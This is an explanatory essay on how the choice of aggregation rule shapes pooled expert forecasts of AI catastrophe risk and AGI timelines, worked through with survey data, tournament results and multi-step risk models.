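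Grace and colleagues describe the answers to the direct questions as close to the "extremely bad" answers. The medians are close, mostly at 5%, but the means are 9% for "extremely bad" outcomes and 14% to 19% for the direct questions. Much the same people answered both, so the difference may come from the answer format. Someone who divides 100% among five outcomes has to leave room for the four that are not "extremely bad", whereas a question about extinction alone doesn't remind people of the other outcomes.

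"Half of the researchers gave 5% or less" is a fair description of the field in 2023. The median of 5% is harder to defend as an estimate of the danger, because it would be the same whether everyone in the upper half had answered 6% or 90%. If the researchers disagree because they hold rival models of AI, the mean of 16% is the better estimate. But only about one in ten said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Some of the high answers are probably guesses, and the mean gives them full weight.

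The geometric mean of odds would be hard to apply here. In the five-outcome question, 36% of participants gave 0% to at least one of the two extreme outcomes, so an analyst might have to replace many zeros with arbitrary positive values.

### The tournament and its zeros

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, had far fewer participants but required much more work from each. The 169 participants were subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record in earlier forecasting contests. They wrote out their reasoning, argued in teams and could revise their answers.

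The organisers reported median estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, which were 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. Grace and colleagues quote wide 95% intervals for these medians, from 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters and from 0.49% to 10% for the AI experts, of whom only 29 answered.

Changing the aggregation rule alters the result far more here than in the survey. Across all groups, the 163 answers on AI extinction included some zeros, and the rest ranged from one in 100 billion to about 92%. The table shows the result of converting each nonzero answer to a yearly risk, pooling these risks, and compounding the pooled risk over the 78 years from 2023 to 2100.

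| Rule | Yearly risk | Risk by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.120% | 8.9% |
| Median | 0.013% | 1.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.0055% | 0.4% |

The 8.9% somewhat overstates the mean of the original answers, because compounding raises the highest yearly risks proportionally less than the others. Even so, the mean yearly risk is about 22 times the geometric mean of odds. The same answers can therefore make the tournament's results look reassuring or alarming, depending on the aggregation rule.

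Seven people answered exactly 0%, and six of them were superforecasters. They probably meant that the risk was negligible, but the geometric mean of odds cannot use a zero. Replacing each zero with one in a million gives a pooled risk of about 0.3%, and replacing it with one in 100 billion, the smallest nonzero answer, gives about 0.2%. Leaving the zeros out gives 0.4%, but that isn't neutral either, because it excludes the most sceptical 4% of the panel. The median barely changes whichever method is used, because including seven more low answers moves the midpoint by only three or four places in the ranking.

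Whether AI accounts for most of the extinction risk does depend on the rule. Dividing the pooled yearly risk from AI by the pooled yearly risk from all causes gives 73% with means, 45% with medians and 40% with geometric means of odds. The estimated risk of extinction from AI is about six to ten times the risk from nuclear war under all three rules, so that comparison depends less on the choice of rule.

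The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for long-run questions they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other participants' answers. The top fifth of superforecasters by this measure had a median of 0.088% for AI extinction, less than a quarter of the figure for all superforecasters. Their scores alone do not show that the lower number is more accurate, because predicting other forecasters' answers is a different skill from predicting what AI will do.

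### Samotsvety's rule

Samotsvety is a small group of forecasters with strong records on public forecasting sites. For its AI forecasts, Samotsvety (2022) dropped the highest and lowest answers and took the geometric mean of odds of the rest. The pooled forecast from eleven members was a 25% chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100, assuming no other catastrophe came before AI was advanced enough to attempt a takeover. Their individual answers ranged from 3% to 91.5%.

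Dropping the extremes sounds like an important step, but here it changed little. Nine answers that pool to 25% have odds of 1 to 3. Putting back the 3% and the 91.5% gives

$$o^* = \left[\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^{9} \times \tfrac{0.03}{0.97} \times \tfrac{0.915}{0.085}\right]^{1/11} \approx 0.37$$

or a probability of 27%. The two dropped answers lie on opposite sides of the rest, so they partly cancel out: the odds of the 3% answer are about 11 times lower than the pooled odds, and those of the 91.5% answer about 32 times higher.

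The choice of members had a larger effect. To reduce in-group bias, Samotsvety also pooled the estimates of the five members who, before joining the group, had not been deeply involved in effective altruism, a movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk, and got 14%.

Two years later, Samotsvety (2024) again published individual answers, this time on a less extreme event, AI causing more than a million deaths in a single year within the next decade. Six members gave probabilities of 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. The group published the geometric mean of odds, 9.7%. The arithmetic mean of the six answers is 17.3%, and the rule the group used in 2022 would have given 11.0%.

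The same post also includes forecasts of other catastrophes, and the aggregation rule changes a ranking among them. The four answers it lists for a third world war that would kill as many people are 10%, 10%, 12% and 40%.

| Rule | AI | Third world war |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 17.3% | 18.0% |
| Median | 13.0% | 11.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 9.7% | 15.5% |

AI ranks above world war on the median but below it on the mean and the geometric mean of odds. The group's summary table gives a pooled 12% for world war and a range that starts at 5%, which suggests that a fifth member answered 5%. With that answer included, AI also leads on the mean, by 17.3% to 15.4%, and trails only on the geometric mean of odds, the rule the group used. With so few forecasters, adding one can change the ranking as much as changing the aggregation rule does.

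### The 2026 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the May and June 2026 round, which asked about a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. It reports median forecasts for different rates of AI progress up to 2030. If AI is still only a capable assistant by then, the median expert puts the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 2%. If AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, the median is 10%.

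Averaging the survey's medians for the slow and rapid scenarios, 2% and 10%, does not generally give the median overall estimate, even if the scenarios are equally likely. Suppose three experts answer 1%, 2% and 10% for the slow scenario and, in the same order, 1%, 30% and 10% for the rapid one. The medians are 2% and 10%, as in the survey, and their average is 6%. But if each expert's two answers are averaged, the overall estimates are 1%, 16% and 10%, and their median is 10%. Means can be combined this way. The scenario means are 4.3% and 13.7%, and their average is 9%, which is also the mean of the experts' overall estimates.

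To guard against this kind of problem, the institute estimated AI's share of total catastrophic risk by calculating the ratio for each respondent and then taking the median of those ratios. In the rapid scenario the median ratio was 67%, which happens to match the ratio of the two medians, 10% for AI and 15% in total. In the slow scenario it was roughly 30%.

The 2022 tournament included a question about a catastrophe of the same size. Its AI experts gave a median of 12% by 2100 without any assumption about the speed of progress, slightly above the 2026 panel's figure for rapid progress. This comparison does not suggest that experts have become more alarmed, though the tournament had few AI experts and the two panels had different members.

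### How the rule compares with wording, format and panel

Changing the aggregation rule can multiply an estimate by a factor ranging from less than 2 to more than 20. Changes to the question and the panel have effects of a similar size, except for one that is far larger.

| What changes | Lower estimate | Higher estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: researchers on AI advances, median or mean | 5% | 16.2% | 3 |
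| Rule: Samotsvety in 2024, geometric mean of odds or mean | 9.7% | 17.3% | 1.8 |
| Rule: tournament, yearly risk, geometric mean of odds or mean | 0.0055% | 0.120% | 22 |
| Wording: AI advances or inability to control AI (medians) | 5% | 10% | 2 |
| Outcome: superforecasters on extinction or on 10% of people dying (medians) | 0.38% | 2.13% | 6 |
| Scenario: 2026 experts on slow or rapid progress (medians) | 2% | 10% | 5 |
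| Panel: superforecasters or AI experts on extinction (medians) | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| Format: the public on human extinction, odds with examples or a percentage (medians) | 1 in 15 million | 5% | 750,000 |

The wording effect in the researchers' survey is large, and its direction is odd. Participants asked about extinction from losing control of AI gave higher answers than those asked about extinction from AI advances, even though the first is one form of the second and so cannot be more probable. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since participants received their question at random and the means differ by 3.2 points, more than two and a half standard errors. Mentioning loss of control probably brings a vivid disaster scenario to mind. No aggregation rule can correct this, because the same wording influences every answer to a given question.

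The format effect appeared in a survey of college graduates that accompanied the tournament. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when they gave a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they gave odds of "1 in X" and saw examples of other unlikely events, such as a lightning strike. Grace and colleagues suggest that AI researchers may be less easily swayed because of their quantitative training, but nobody in their survey was asked to use the odds format, so this remains a guess. The tournament's participants may have had a different anchor. Their briefing on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%.

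The effect of the aggregation rule also depends on the format of the answers. People who think in whole percentages write 0%, 1%, 5% or 10%, and the mean of their answers is a few times the median. If they think in odds instead, they may write one in a thousand or one in a billion, and the geometric mean of odds can then fall far below the mean. The ratio of 22 in the tournament is partly due to how participants expressed very small risks.

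How worried each group is relative to the others depends on the question. In 2022, superforecasters were far less worried than AI experts about extinction. In the 2026 panel, they were slightly more worried than experts about a smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050. Their median was 70%, against 62% for experts and 35% for the public. Superforecasters evidently think AI could do serious harm but doubt that a disaster would end in extinction.

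*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 short-run questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and finds that superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well, so their track record gives little reason to favor either group. The institute's companion article, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, reports that taking the median improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation over individual forecasters, which is a good reason to pool forecasts. But the more accurate forecasters were neither more nor less worried about existential risk, so weighting people by their short-run accuracy would not tell us whether the chance of extinction is nearer 0.38% or 3%.

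## Surveys of AI timelines: combining whole probability curves

An expert's estimate of extinction risk is one number, but an estimate of when AI will reach some level of ability is a curve. This curve, a cumulative distribution, gives the probability that AI will have reached that level by each year. Timeline surveys have to combine hundreds of these curves into one.

Participants in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI each gave only three pairs of a year and a probability. About half of them, chosen at random, were given the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90% and wrote how many years it would take to reach each one. The others were given three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and wrote the probability that the event would happen within each. Grace and colleagues then fitted a gamma distribution, a two-parameter curve often used for waiting times, to each person's three pairs. They chose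 the curve with the smallest total squared difference from the three stated probabilities, then took the mean of everyone's curves, year by year.

Respondents answered two questions that sound almost the same, one about when unaided machines will be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and the other about when they will be able to do so for every *occupation*. In the 2023 survey, the mean curve reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

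The year 2047 is when the average of the researchers' probability curves crosses 50%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, calls it a "median estimate", which is easily misread as meaning that half the researchers named an earlier year and half a later one.

### Combining probabilities or combining years

Suppose expert A's probability rises in a straight line from 0% in 2030 to 100% in 2050, and expert B's rises from 0% in 2030 to 100% in 2110. There are two ways to average them. Vertical combination picks a year and averages the probabilities. In 2046, A is at 80% and B is at 20%, so the mean is 50%. Horizontal combination picks a probability and averages the years. A reaches 50% in 2040 and B in 2070, so the mean is 2055. If $F_i(t)$ is expert $i$'s probability by year $t$, and $F_i^{-1}(p)$ is the year in which that expert's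 curve reaches probability $p$, the two rules are

$$\bar F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \bar t(p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i^{-1}(p)$$

| Probability | Expert A | Expert B | Mean of probabilities (vertical) | Mean of years (horizontal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2032 | 2038 | 2033 | 2035 |
| 50% | 2040 | 2070 | 2046 | 2055 |
| 90% | 2048 | 2102 | 2094 | 2075 |

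The vertical mean spans 61 years between its 10% and 90% points, compared with 40 for the horizontal mean. It is wider because it includes the disagreement between A and B as uncertainty about the date. The horizontal mean gives a date and an amount of uncertainty that are each between those of A and B.

With the median, it makes no difference whether we combine the experts' probabilities for each year or their years for each probability. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, uses this property and calls it "probably a theorem", without proving it. The proof is short for an odd number of experts with steadily rising curves. For example, if three experts' median probability for 2050 is at least 30%, then at least two of them reach 30% by 2050, so the median year for 30% is 2050 or earlier. The same steps work in reverse, so the two medians give the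 same curve.

With an even number of experts, the convention of averaging the middle two answers can break the rule. For example, the "median" of A and B alone is 2046 or 2055, depending on the direction. In a survey with hundreds of answers, the middle two are usually too close together for this to matter.

The mean of years has a worse problem because some people answer "never", which Grace and colleagues recorded as 100 million years. Among the 875 people asked to name years for the task question, four such answers would be enough to produce the mean of about 457,000 years that Adamczewski reports for the 90% level. The median at that level was 50 years. At the 50% level, the mean was 1,310 years and the median was 20.

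Very late dates distort the mean even when a survey limits how late an answer can be. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 that had a separate box for "never" and allowed no year after 5000. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075, and the means were 2036, 2081 and 2183.

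Averaging probabilities avoids this problem. A respondent who answers "never" contributes a probability of about 0% for every year of interest, whether the analyst records the answer as 100 million years or a billion. Grace and colleagues found that their results were not sensitive to this choice.

### From 2047 to 2073

Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers in December 2024. He merged the answers about tasks and occupations, giving each question equal weight, and took the median of the curves instead of the mean. The resulting curve reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103.

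Most of the shift from 2047 to 2073 comes from merging the questions rather than from choosing the median. Adamczewski notes that his method gives 50% dates "very similar" to 2047 and 2116 when he applies it to each question separately.

One can also estimate the effect of merging using the mean instead of the median. With equal weights, the mean of the merged answers lies halfway between the two mean curves in every year. In 2037 the task curve is at about 31% and the occupation curve at 10%, so their average is just above 20%. In 2080 they are at about 66% and 35%, for an average of about 50%. These figures assume straight lines between the published points. The real curves probably rise faster at first and then level off, in which case the average would reach 50% a few years before 2080.

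| Answers and rule | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Merged, mean (estimated) | about 2037 | 2070s | after 2110 |
| Merged, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The occupation date is 2110 in Adamczewski's rerun and 2116 in the paper.)

Merging the two questions moves the 50% date by about 25 years or more. Then using the median instead of the mean changes that date little, but it moves the 20% date about eleven years later and the 80% date earlier, to 2103, which is before the 80% date that the mean gives for either question alone.

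Adamczewski has "moderate" confidence that merging is an improvement. His main argument is that a single merged date would make it harder for people citing the survey to pick the more convenient one. He looked at 20 articles that cite the survey and found seven that reported a date for either question. Six gave only the task date, one gave both, and none gave only the occupation date.

The case against merging is that 2073 isn't close to the 50% date for either question, and that merging hides a contradiction between the two results. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, so the occupation date should be no later than the task date, yet it is 69 years later. Grace and colleagues don't know why, but they point out that only the task question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, and that the occupation question came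 after a series of questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver.

Adamczewski replies that the earlier analyses already merged answers from the two question formats, years and probabilities, even though those answers also differ widely. The point about consistency is fair, but it could equally justify publishing more of the results separately. "2047 or 2116, depending on the wording" is more informative about what researchers thought in 2023 than the combined figure of 2073.

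### Why the two curves cross

Adamczewski plotted the mean and the median for six milestones: all tasks, all occupations, and the jobs of truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. In all six, the mean curve is higher in early years, giving a greater chance that the milestone comes soon, but the median curve later overtakes it. The median curve is therefore steeper, with its probability concentrated in fewer years.

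An extreme case shows why. Suppose nine experts are each certain of a different year: 2030, 2040 and so on up to 2110. The mean curve rises by about 11 percentage points at each of those years. The median curve stays at 0% until 2070, the fifth expert's date, and then jumps to 100%, so it shows no uncertainty about the date even though all nine experts disagree. In 2040 the mean is 22% and the median is 0%, while in 2080 the mean is 67% and the median is 100%.

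The survey answers show a milder version of this. For the automation of all occupations, a large majority of the fitted curves are still very low in 2040 and 2060, but a minority are high and lift the mean well above the median. In 2080 and 2100, the curves form one big cluster near 0% and another near 100%. By 2200 the median is above the mean. By 2500 most curves are close to 100%, and a minority of low ones pulls the mean down. Opinion about tasks never splits into two such clear clusters, but the mean and median still cross.

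The crossing also appears in raw answers, so curve fitting can't be the whole explanation. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a survey in which 265 AI researchers gave the probability that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by three dates. The mean and median were 12% and 1% for 2024, 34% and 25% for 2034, and 61% and 70% for 2100.

The median may be a poor guide for anyone preparing for an early arrival, since the minority who expect it soon may be right. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is better than the mean here, and chose it mainly because it works the same way in both directions.

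Adamczewski is more confident about another change, showing how far apart the researchers are. For 2048, where the merged median is 20%, a quarter of the curves are below 1% and another quarter are above 60%. For 2103, the middle half of the curves runs from 25% to 100%. The shaded band in the published charts is much narrower because it shows the statistical uncertainty in the mean, which is quite small with so many participants, even though they disagree widely.

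### The geometric mean of odds and winsorizing

Adamczewski could not apply the geometric mean of odds directly, because it fails on answers of 0% or 100%. In nearly every year, many of the fitted curves are so close to 0% or 100% that the computer stores them as exactly that. The rounding also adds a bias, because computers store numbers very close to 0 more precisely than numbers very close to 1. For example, a probability of one in a billion billion is stored accurately, but one minus that probability is rounded to exactly 100%. Better arithmetic could fix the rounding, but many participants entered 0% or 100% themselves.

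Winsorizing gets around this by replacing answers beyond a chosen limit with the limit itself. Suppose five experts give 0%, 1%, 5%, 30% and 95% for some year. Their arithmetic mean is 26.2%. The geometric mean of odds depends on the limits:

| Limits | Answers after winsorizing | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% and 99.9% | 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 30%, 95% | 7.8% |
| 1% and 99% | 1%, 1%, 5%, 30%, 95% | 11.8% |
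| 10% and 90% | 10%, 10%, 10%, 30%, 90% | 26.0% |

The limits change the result so much that Adamczewski rejected the method for a headline figure, but it does help show how the arithmetic mean behaves. On the survey data, for both tasks and occupations, the arithmetic mean was roughly equal to a geometric mean of odds with limits at 10% and 90%. Averaging the probabilities therefore works roughly as if no researcher could be more than 90% sure of anything. Adamczewski finds this extreme, especially since half the participants were asked for the years in which their probability would reach 10% and 90%.

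This informal comparison doesn't prove that the arithmetic mean is wrong. Some kind of cap is sensible if the people who typed 0% and 100% were overconfident, but the survey contains no evidence about how confident they should have been.

### Curve shapes and question formats

The choice of curve could have mattered a lot, because a gamma distribution can't generally pass through three given points. Adamczewski found that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. One participant gave a milestone a 90% probability within 150 years, but the probability on the fitted curve was 99.98%, which raises the odds more than 500-fold. Adamczewski replaced the gamma distributions with flexible curves that match all three points exactly, and also tried other standard families and a different measure of fit, but the pooled curve barely changed.

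Adamczewski doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small. It may be partly because an error's effect on the mean depends on its size in percentage points, not in odds. Raising one person's 90% to 99.98% shifts the average of a thousand curves by only a hundredth of a percentage point. Even if 15% of the curves were ten points too high in the same year, the mean would be only 1.5 points too high. A geometric mean of odds would be far more sensitive to bad fits.

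The question format has a much larger effect. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that each participant kept the same format throughout the survey. For the task question, those who named years for given probabilities reached 50% after 17 years on average, or 2040, while those who gave probabilities for given years reached it after 34 years, or 2057. The published 2047 blends the two. On the retail salesperson question, the median participant asked directly about 2043 gave a 50% chance that machines could do the job by then, but about 85% of those asked for the year in which the chance would reach 50% named 2043 or earlier.

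Respondents were randomly assigned a format, so the 17-year gap can't come from real differences of opinion between the groups. The gap is larger than the 13-year shift in the forecast for tasks between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, from 2060 to 2047. That shift is still real, because both surveys used both formats, and even the longer of the two 2023 forecasts is shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. To test whether the shift was due to chance, Grace and colleagues used another rule, comparing trimmed means of the years people named, and also found a drop, of 12.5 years (95% interval 7.6 to 17.4).

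Comparisons over longer periods depend on which point on the curve is used. Between 2016 and 2023, the 50% date for tasks moved 14 years earlier, from 2061 to 2047, but the 10% date moved two years later, from 2025 to 2027. Someone who looked only at the 10% date would conclude that researchers had become slightly more cautious.

### Newer surveys

All these dates reflect researchers' views in October 2023. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, and in October 2025 it described the results as "coming soon".

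The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel also forecasts timelines. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports medians from the panel's April and May 2026 round. The panelists considered artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercially available system that outperforms even very good professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. They first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists. Then they forecast when this would happen, assuming that it does. The median expert gave a probability of 80% and a year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

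Asking separately whether AGI will ever arrive and, if so, when keeps "never" out of the dates, but it also makes AGI look closer, because the dates assume it will arrive. An expert with the median views would give AGI an 80% chance of ever arriving and, if it does, a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, which makes the overall chance by 2050 40%. The overall chance would reach 50% only in about 2057 or 2058, when the conditional chance reached 62.5%. The difference between the panel's 2050 and the 2047 from 2023 also doesn't show that experts now expect AGI later, because the panel's definition leaves out physical work, its date is conditional, and it uses the median rather than the mean.

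Other recent sources don't pool curves. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that most respondents expect AGI-like systems within a few years. We can infer from this that the median respondent does too, but not how late the other answers were. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that some experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. "As soon as" describes the early end of a range, so this date isn't comparable with a 50% date from a survey.

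Some evidence suggests that forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected less than happened, superforecasters least of all. In the 2026 panel, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would be able to do software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. Before the survey closed in May, a model had reached 3.1 hours. If most of a panel errs in the same direction, neither the mean nor the median can remove the error. But when the shared error is to expect progress too late, the mean is likely to be closer than the median to the truth about the near future, because it gives early dates a higher probability.

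## Multi-step risk models: combining experts before or after multiplying the steps

The 2026 panel forecast AGI in two steps, first whether it will arrive before 2100 and then, if so, when. Multiplying the median answers gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, but that is the forecast of a hypothetical expert who gave the median answer to both questions. Many AI risk estimates have more steps, each with a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened. The product is the probability that every step happens. With several experts, an analyst can pool the answers to each step and then multiply, or multiply each expert's answers and then pool the products.

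Suppose one expert gives a probability of 90% for each step of a two-step risk, and another gives 10% for each. Multiplying each expert's answers gives 81% and 1%, which have a mean of 41%. Averaging the experts' answers first gives 50% for each step, and multiplying those gives 25%.

The order can matter much more with the median. Suppose three experts give probabilities of (90%, 10%), (10%, 90%) and (80%, 80%) for two steps. The median is 80% for each step, so the product of the medians is 64%. The experts' own products are 9%, 9% and 64%, and their median is 9%. Pooling each step first gives the same result as the third expert's estimates, because that expert is in the middle on each step, despite having the highest overall estimate of the three.

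| Rule | Two experts: pool, then multiply | Two experts: multiply, then pool | Three experts: pool, then multiply | Three experts: multiply, then pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 25% | 41% | 36% | 27% |
| Median | 25% | 41% | 64% | 9% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 25% | 17% | 38% | 21% |
| Geometric mean of probabilities | 9% | 9% | 17% | 17% |

Only the geometric mean of probabilities gives the same result in both orders, because it consists entirely of multiplication. It still has the defect that its result depends on whether we ask for the probability that an event happens or that it doesn't.

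### Why the order matters

A person's answers to different steps are usually related. Someone who thinks advanced AI will be hard to control may give high probabilities all the way along the chain. If $x_i$ and $y_i$ are expert $i$'s answers to two steps, the mean of the products is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i y_i = \bar{x}\,\bar{y} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})$$

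The last term is the covariance. It is positive when experts who give one step a high probability tend to give the other a high probability too. In the first example, each expert's estimates for both steps are 40 points from the mean in the same direction, so the covariance is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, which is the gap between 25% and 41%. In the second example, two of the three experts give one step a high probability and the other a low one, so the covariance is negative and multiplying first lowers the mean from 36% to 27%.

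The gap grows with the number of steps. If the first two experts gave 90% and 10% for each of five steps, the mean of their products would be 29.5%, while multiplying their mean probabilities for each step would give 3.1%.

The effect reverses when any one of several routes is enough for disaster. If the same two experts give 90% and 10% for each of two independent routes, their totals are 99% and 19%, which average 59%. Averaging their estimates for each route first gives 50% per route and 75% in total. So when some experts give consistently higher estimates than others, averaging each step or route first understates the risk from a chain of steps and overstates the risk from alternative routes.

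### When each order is defensible

Multiplying before averaging suits experts who hold rival models of how AI will develop. Suppose one expert gives each of two steps a 90% chance and the other gives each 10%. If one of their models is right and each is equally likely, the chance of disaster is the average of 81% and 1%, or 41%. Averaging each step separately ignores the evidence that the first step would provide about which model is right. If that step happens, the expert who gave it 90% should get nine times as much weight on the second step as the one who gave it 10%. The pooled estimate for the second step is then 82%, and 50% × 82% is again 41%.

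Pooling the estimates for each step before multiplying makes sense when different people know about different steps. A malware specialist and an expert on hospital networks may each know about only one part of an attack, and if nobody has answered every question, there are no individual products to pool. Pooling first also helps when errors are random. If each answer is the true probability plus a random error, and the errors at different steps are unrelated, both orders give the right mean in the long run, but averaging each step first cancels slightly more of the noise.

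With the median, which order to use depends on what the reader wants to know. In the three-person panel, the median expert puts the whole risk at 9%. Multiplying the medians for each step gives 64%, which is not a middle view of the whole risk, though each median correctly describes opinion on its own step.

### Mixing answers from different people

*'Dissolving' AI Risk* (Bates, 2022) was an entry in a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that offered prizes for arguments that would change its views on AI. The fund's central estimate of the chance of catastrophe, given the invention of AGI, was 15%, and it considered a move below 7% or above 35% a major change. Bates started from Joe Carlsmith's six-step model, which gave about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 with Carlsmith's own numbers. Bates removed the deadline, counted only catastrophes from AI that nobody controls,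 and drew on a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert.

| Step, assuming the earlier ones | All respondents | Self-described experts |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
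| AGI gets inputs that let it do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It goes on to disempower roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| **Product of the steps** | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| **Whole risk, asked directly** | 23.2% | 39.1% |

These pooled answers are geometric means of odds, with answers of 0% and 100% changed to 1% and 99%. The product for all respondents is close to their direct answer, and both are fairly close to the fund's 15%.

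Bates argued that such point estimates hide how uncertain each step is, and borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to explain why we see no alien civilizations. Bates made each synthetic forecast by drawing one survey answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplying them. A single forecast may therefore combine one person's view of alignment with another's view of whether humanity could stop a misbehaving AI.

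A single low answer is enough to make the product low, so low forecasts outnumber high ones. More than half of the synthetic forecasts were below 3% and a third were below 1%, while 7.6% were above 35%. Their geometric mean of odds was 1.6%, which became the headline estimate. The median was higher but still below 3%, and the arithmetic mean was 9.65%. Whether the result fell within the fund's range of 7% to 35% therefore depended on the choice of average.

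In a smaller example from Bates, each of two steps has a probability of either 3% or 33%. The four combinations give products of 0.09%, 0.99%, 0.99% and 10.9%, so the risk is below 1% in three cases out of four, although the mean is 3.2%.

This calculation treats the two steps as independent. If instead one person gave both low answers and another gave both high answers, only the products 0.09% and 10.9% remain, so the risk is below 1% in half the cases and the mean rises to 5.5%. The geometric mean of odds, the kind of average used for the headline, stays at about 1% either way. In this example, mixing people's answers therefore has a large effect only on the mean and the share of low-risk cases. The essay was mainly about that share, and concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world.

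Drawing the steps independently also makes the arithmetic mean of the synthetic forecasts equal to the product of the mean steps, apart from sampling error. The 9.65%, like the 25% in the two-expert example, is therefore the result of averaging each step across people before multiplying. If respondents who were worried about one step tended to be worried about the others too, multiplying each person's own steps before averaging would have given a higher figure.

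### The objections and the replies

The sharpest exchange was about the geometric mean. A reader who worked at the foundation behind the fund, but had no part in the prizes, accepted it for pooling experts' forecasts but not for averaging over the worlds we might live in. In their example, coin A is fair, and coin B lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, but you don't know which. You win only if both land heads, so your chance is either 1% or 49%. A bet pays $80 if you win and costs $20 if you lose. The arithmetic mean of the two chances is 25%, at which the bet gains $5 on average, so you should take it. The geometric mean of odds gives about 9%, at which the bet appears to lose $11 on average.

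As a compromise, the reader proposed pooling the experts' answers to each step with the geometric mean, describing the remaining uncertainty with a distribution, multiplying the steps, and taking the arithmetic mean of the result. Bates replied that there might be no principled reason to prefer either average here, because each reduces the distribution to a single number. That number can mislead whichever average is used.

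Another reader objected that probabilities of probabilities collapse into ordinary probabilities. The reader argued that a 7.6% chance of the risk being above 35% contributes more than 2.6 percentage points by itself, so the total cannot be 1.6%. Bates answered with the example of a house whose yearly fire risk appears to be 10%. A builder explains that the risk is 50% if a bad electrician did the wiring and 1% otherwise. It's worth finding out who did the work, because the owner can save on insurance if the risk is 1% but should replace the wiring or sell if it is 50%.

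That is a good reason to look at the distribution, but it doesn't justify using 1.6% as a betting probability. The first reader also pointed out that many distributions can give the same overall risk. A 10% risk can be an even chance of 1% or 19%, or a 10% chance of 99.1% and a 90% chance of 0.1%. Whether the second distribution makes safety work look hopeless depends on whether the work can change which case we are in. We can't tell that from a survey in which people disagree about how difficult alignment is, because some respondents may be describing fixed facts about the technology, while others may be predicting choices that policy could change, such as who gets to develop AGI.

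A third group of objections concerned the chain itself. Some respondents probably gave answers near 50% to avoid seeming overconfident, or forgot to assume that the earlier steps had happened. Such errors lower the product of a long chain, but would raise the total in a model with many alternative routes to disaster. Bates agreed that the model's structure was a separate source of uncertainty, but said that a search had found only one explicit model with probabilities, Carlsmith's, and ten reviews that put new numbers into it. Bates also agreed to limit some conclusions to the particular catastrophe in the contest.

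When a reader asked whether the respondents' answers or the 1.6% was wrong, Bates said the answers were, because people had given single numbers where they should have been uncertain. This makes it hard to defend the essay's description of 1.6% as the community's best guess. When asked directly, the same community gave answers that pool to 23.2% under the same rule.

### How current risk models pass uncertainty on

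SaferAI's cyber risk models keep each expert's answers together. After rounds of discussion, each expert gives a best guess for every factor, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between them. Murray and colleagues fit a curve to each set of answers. A simulation then picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves, and calculates the total risk. After many repetitions, the mean result is the plain average of the experts' expected totals. In the two-expert example, this method would give 41%.

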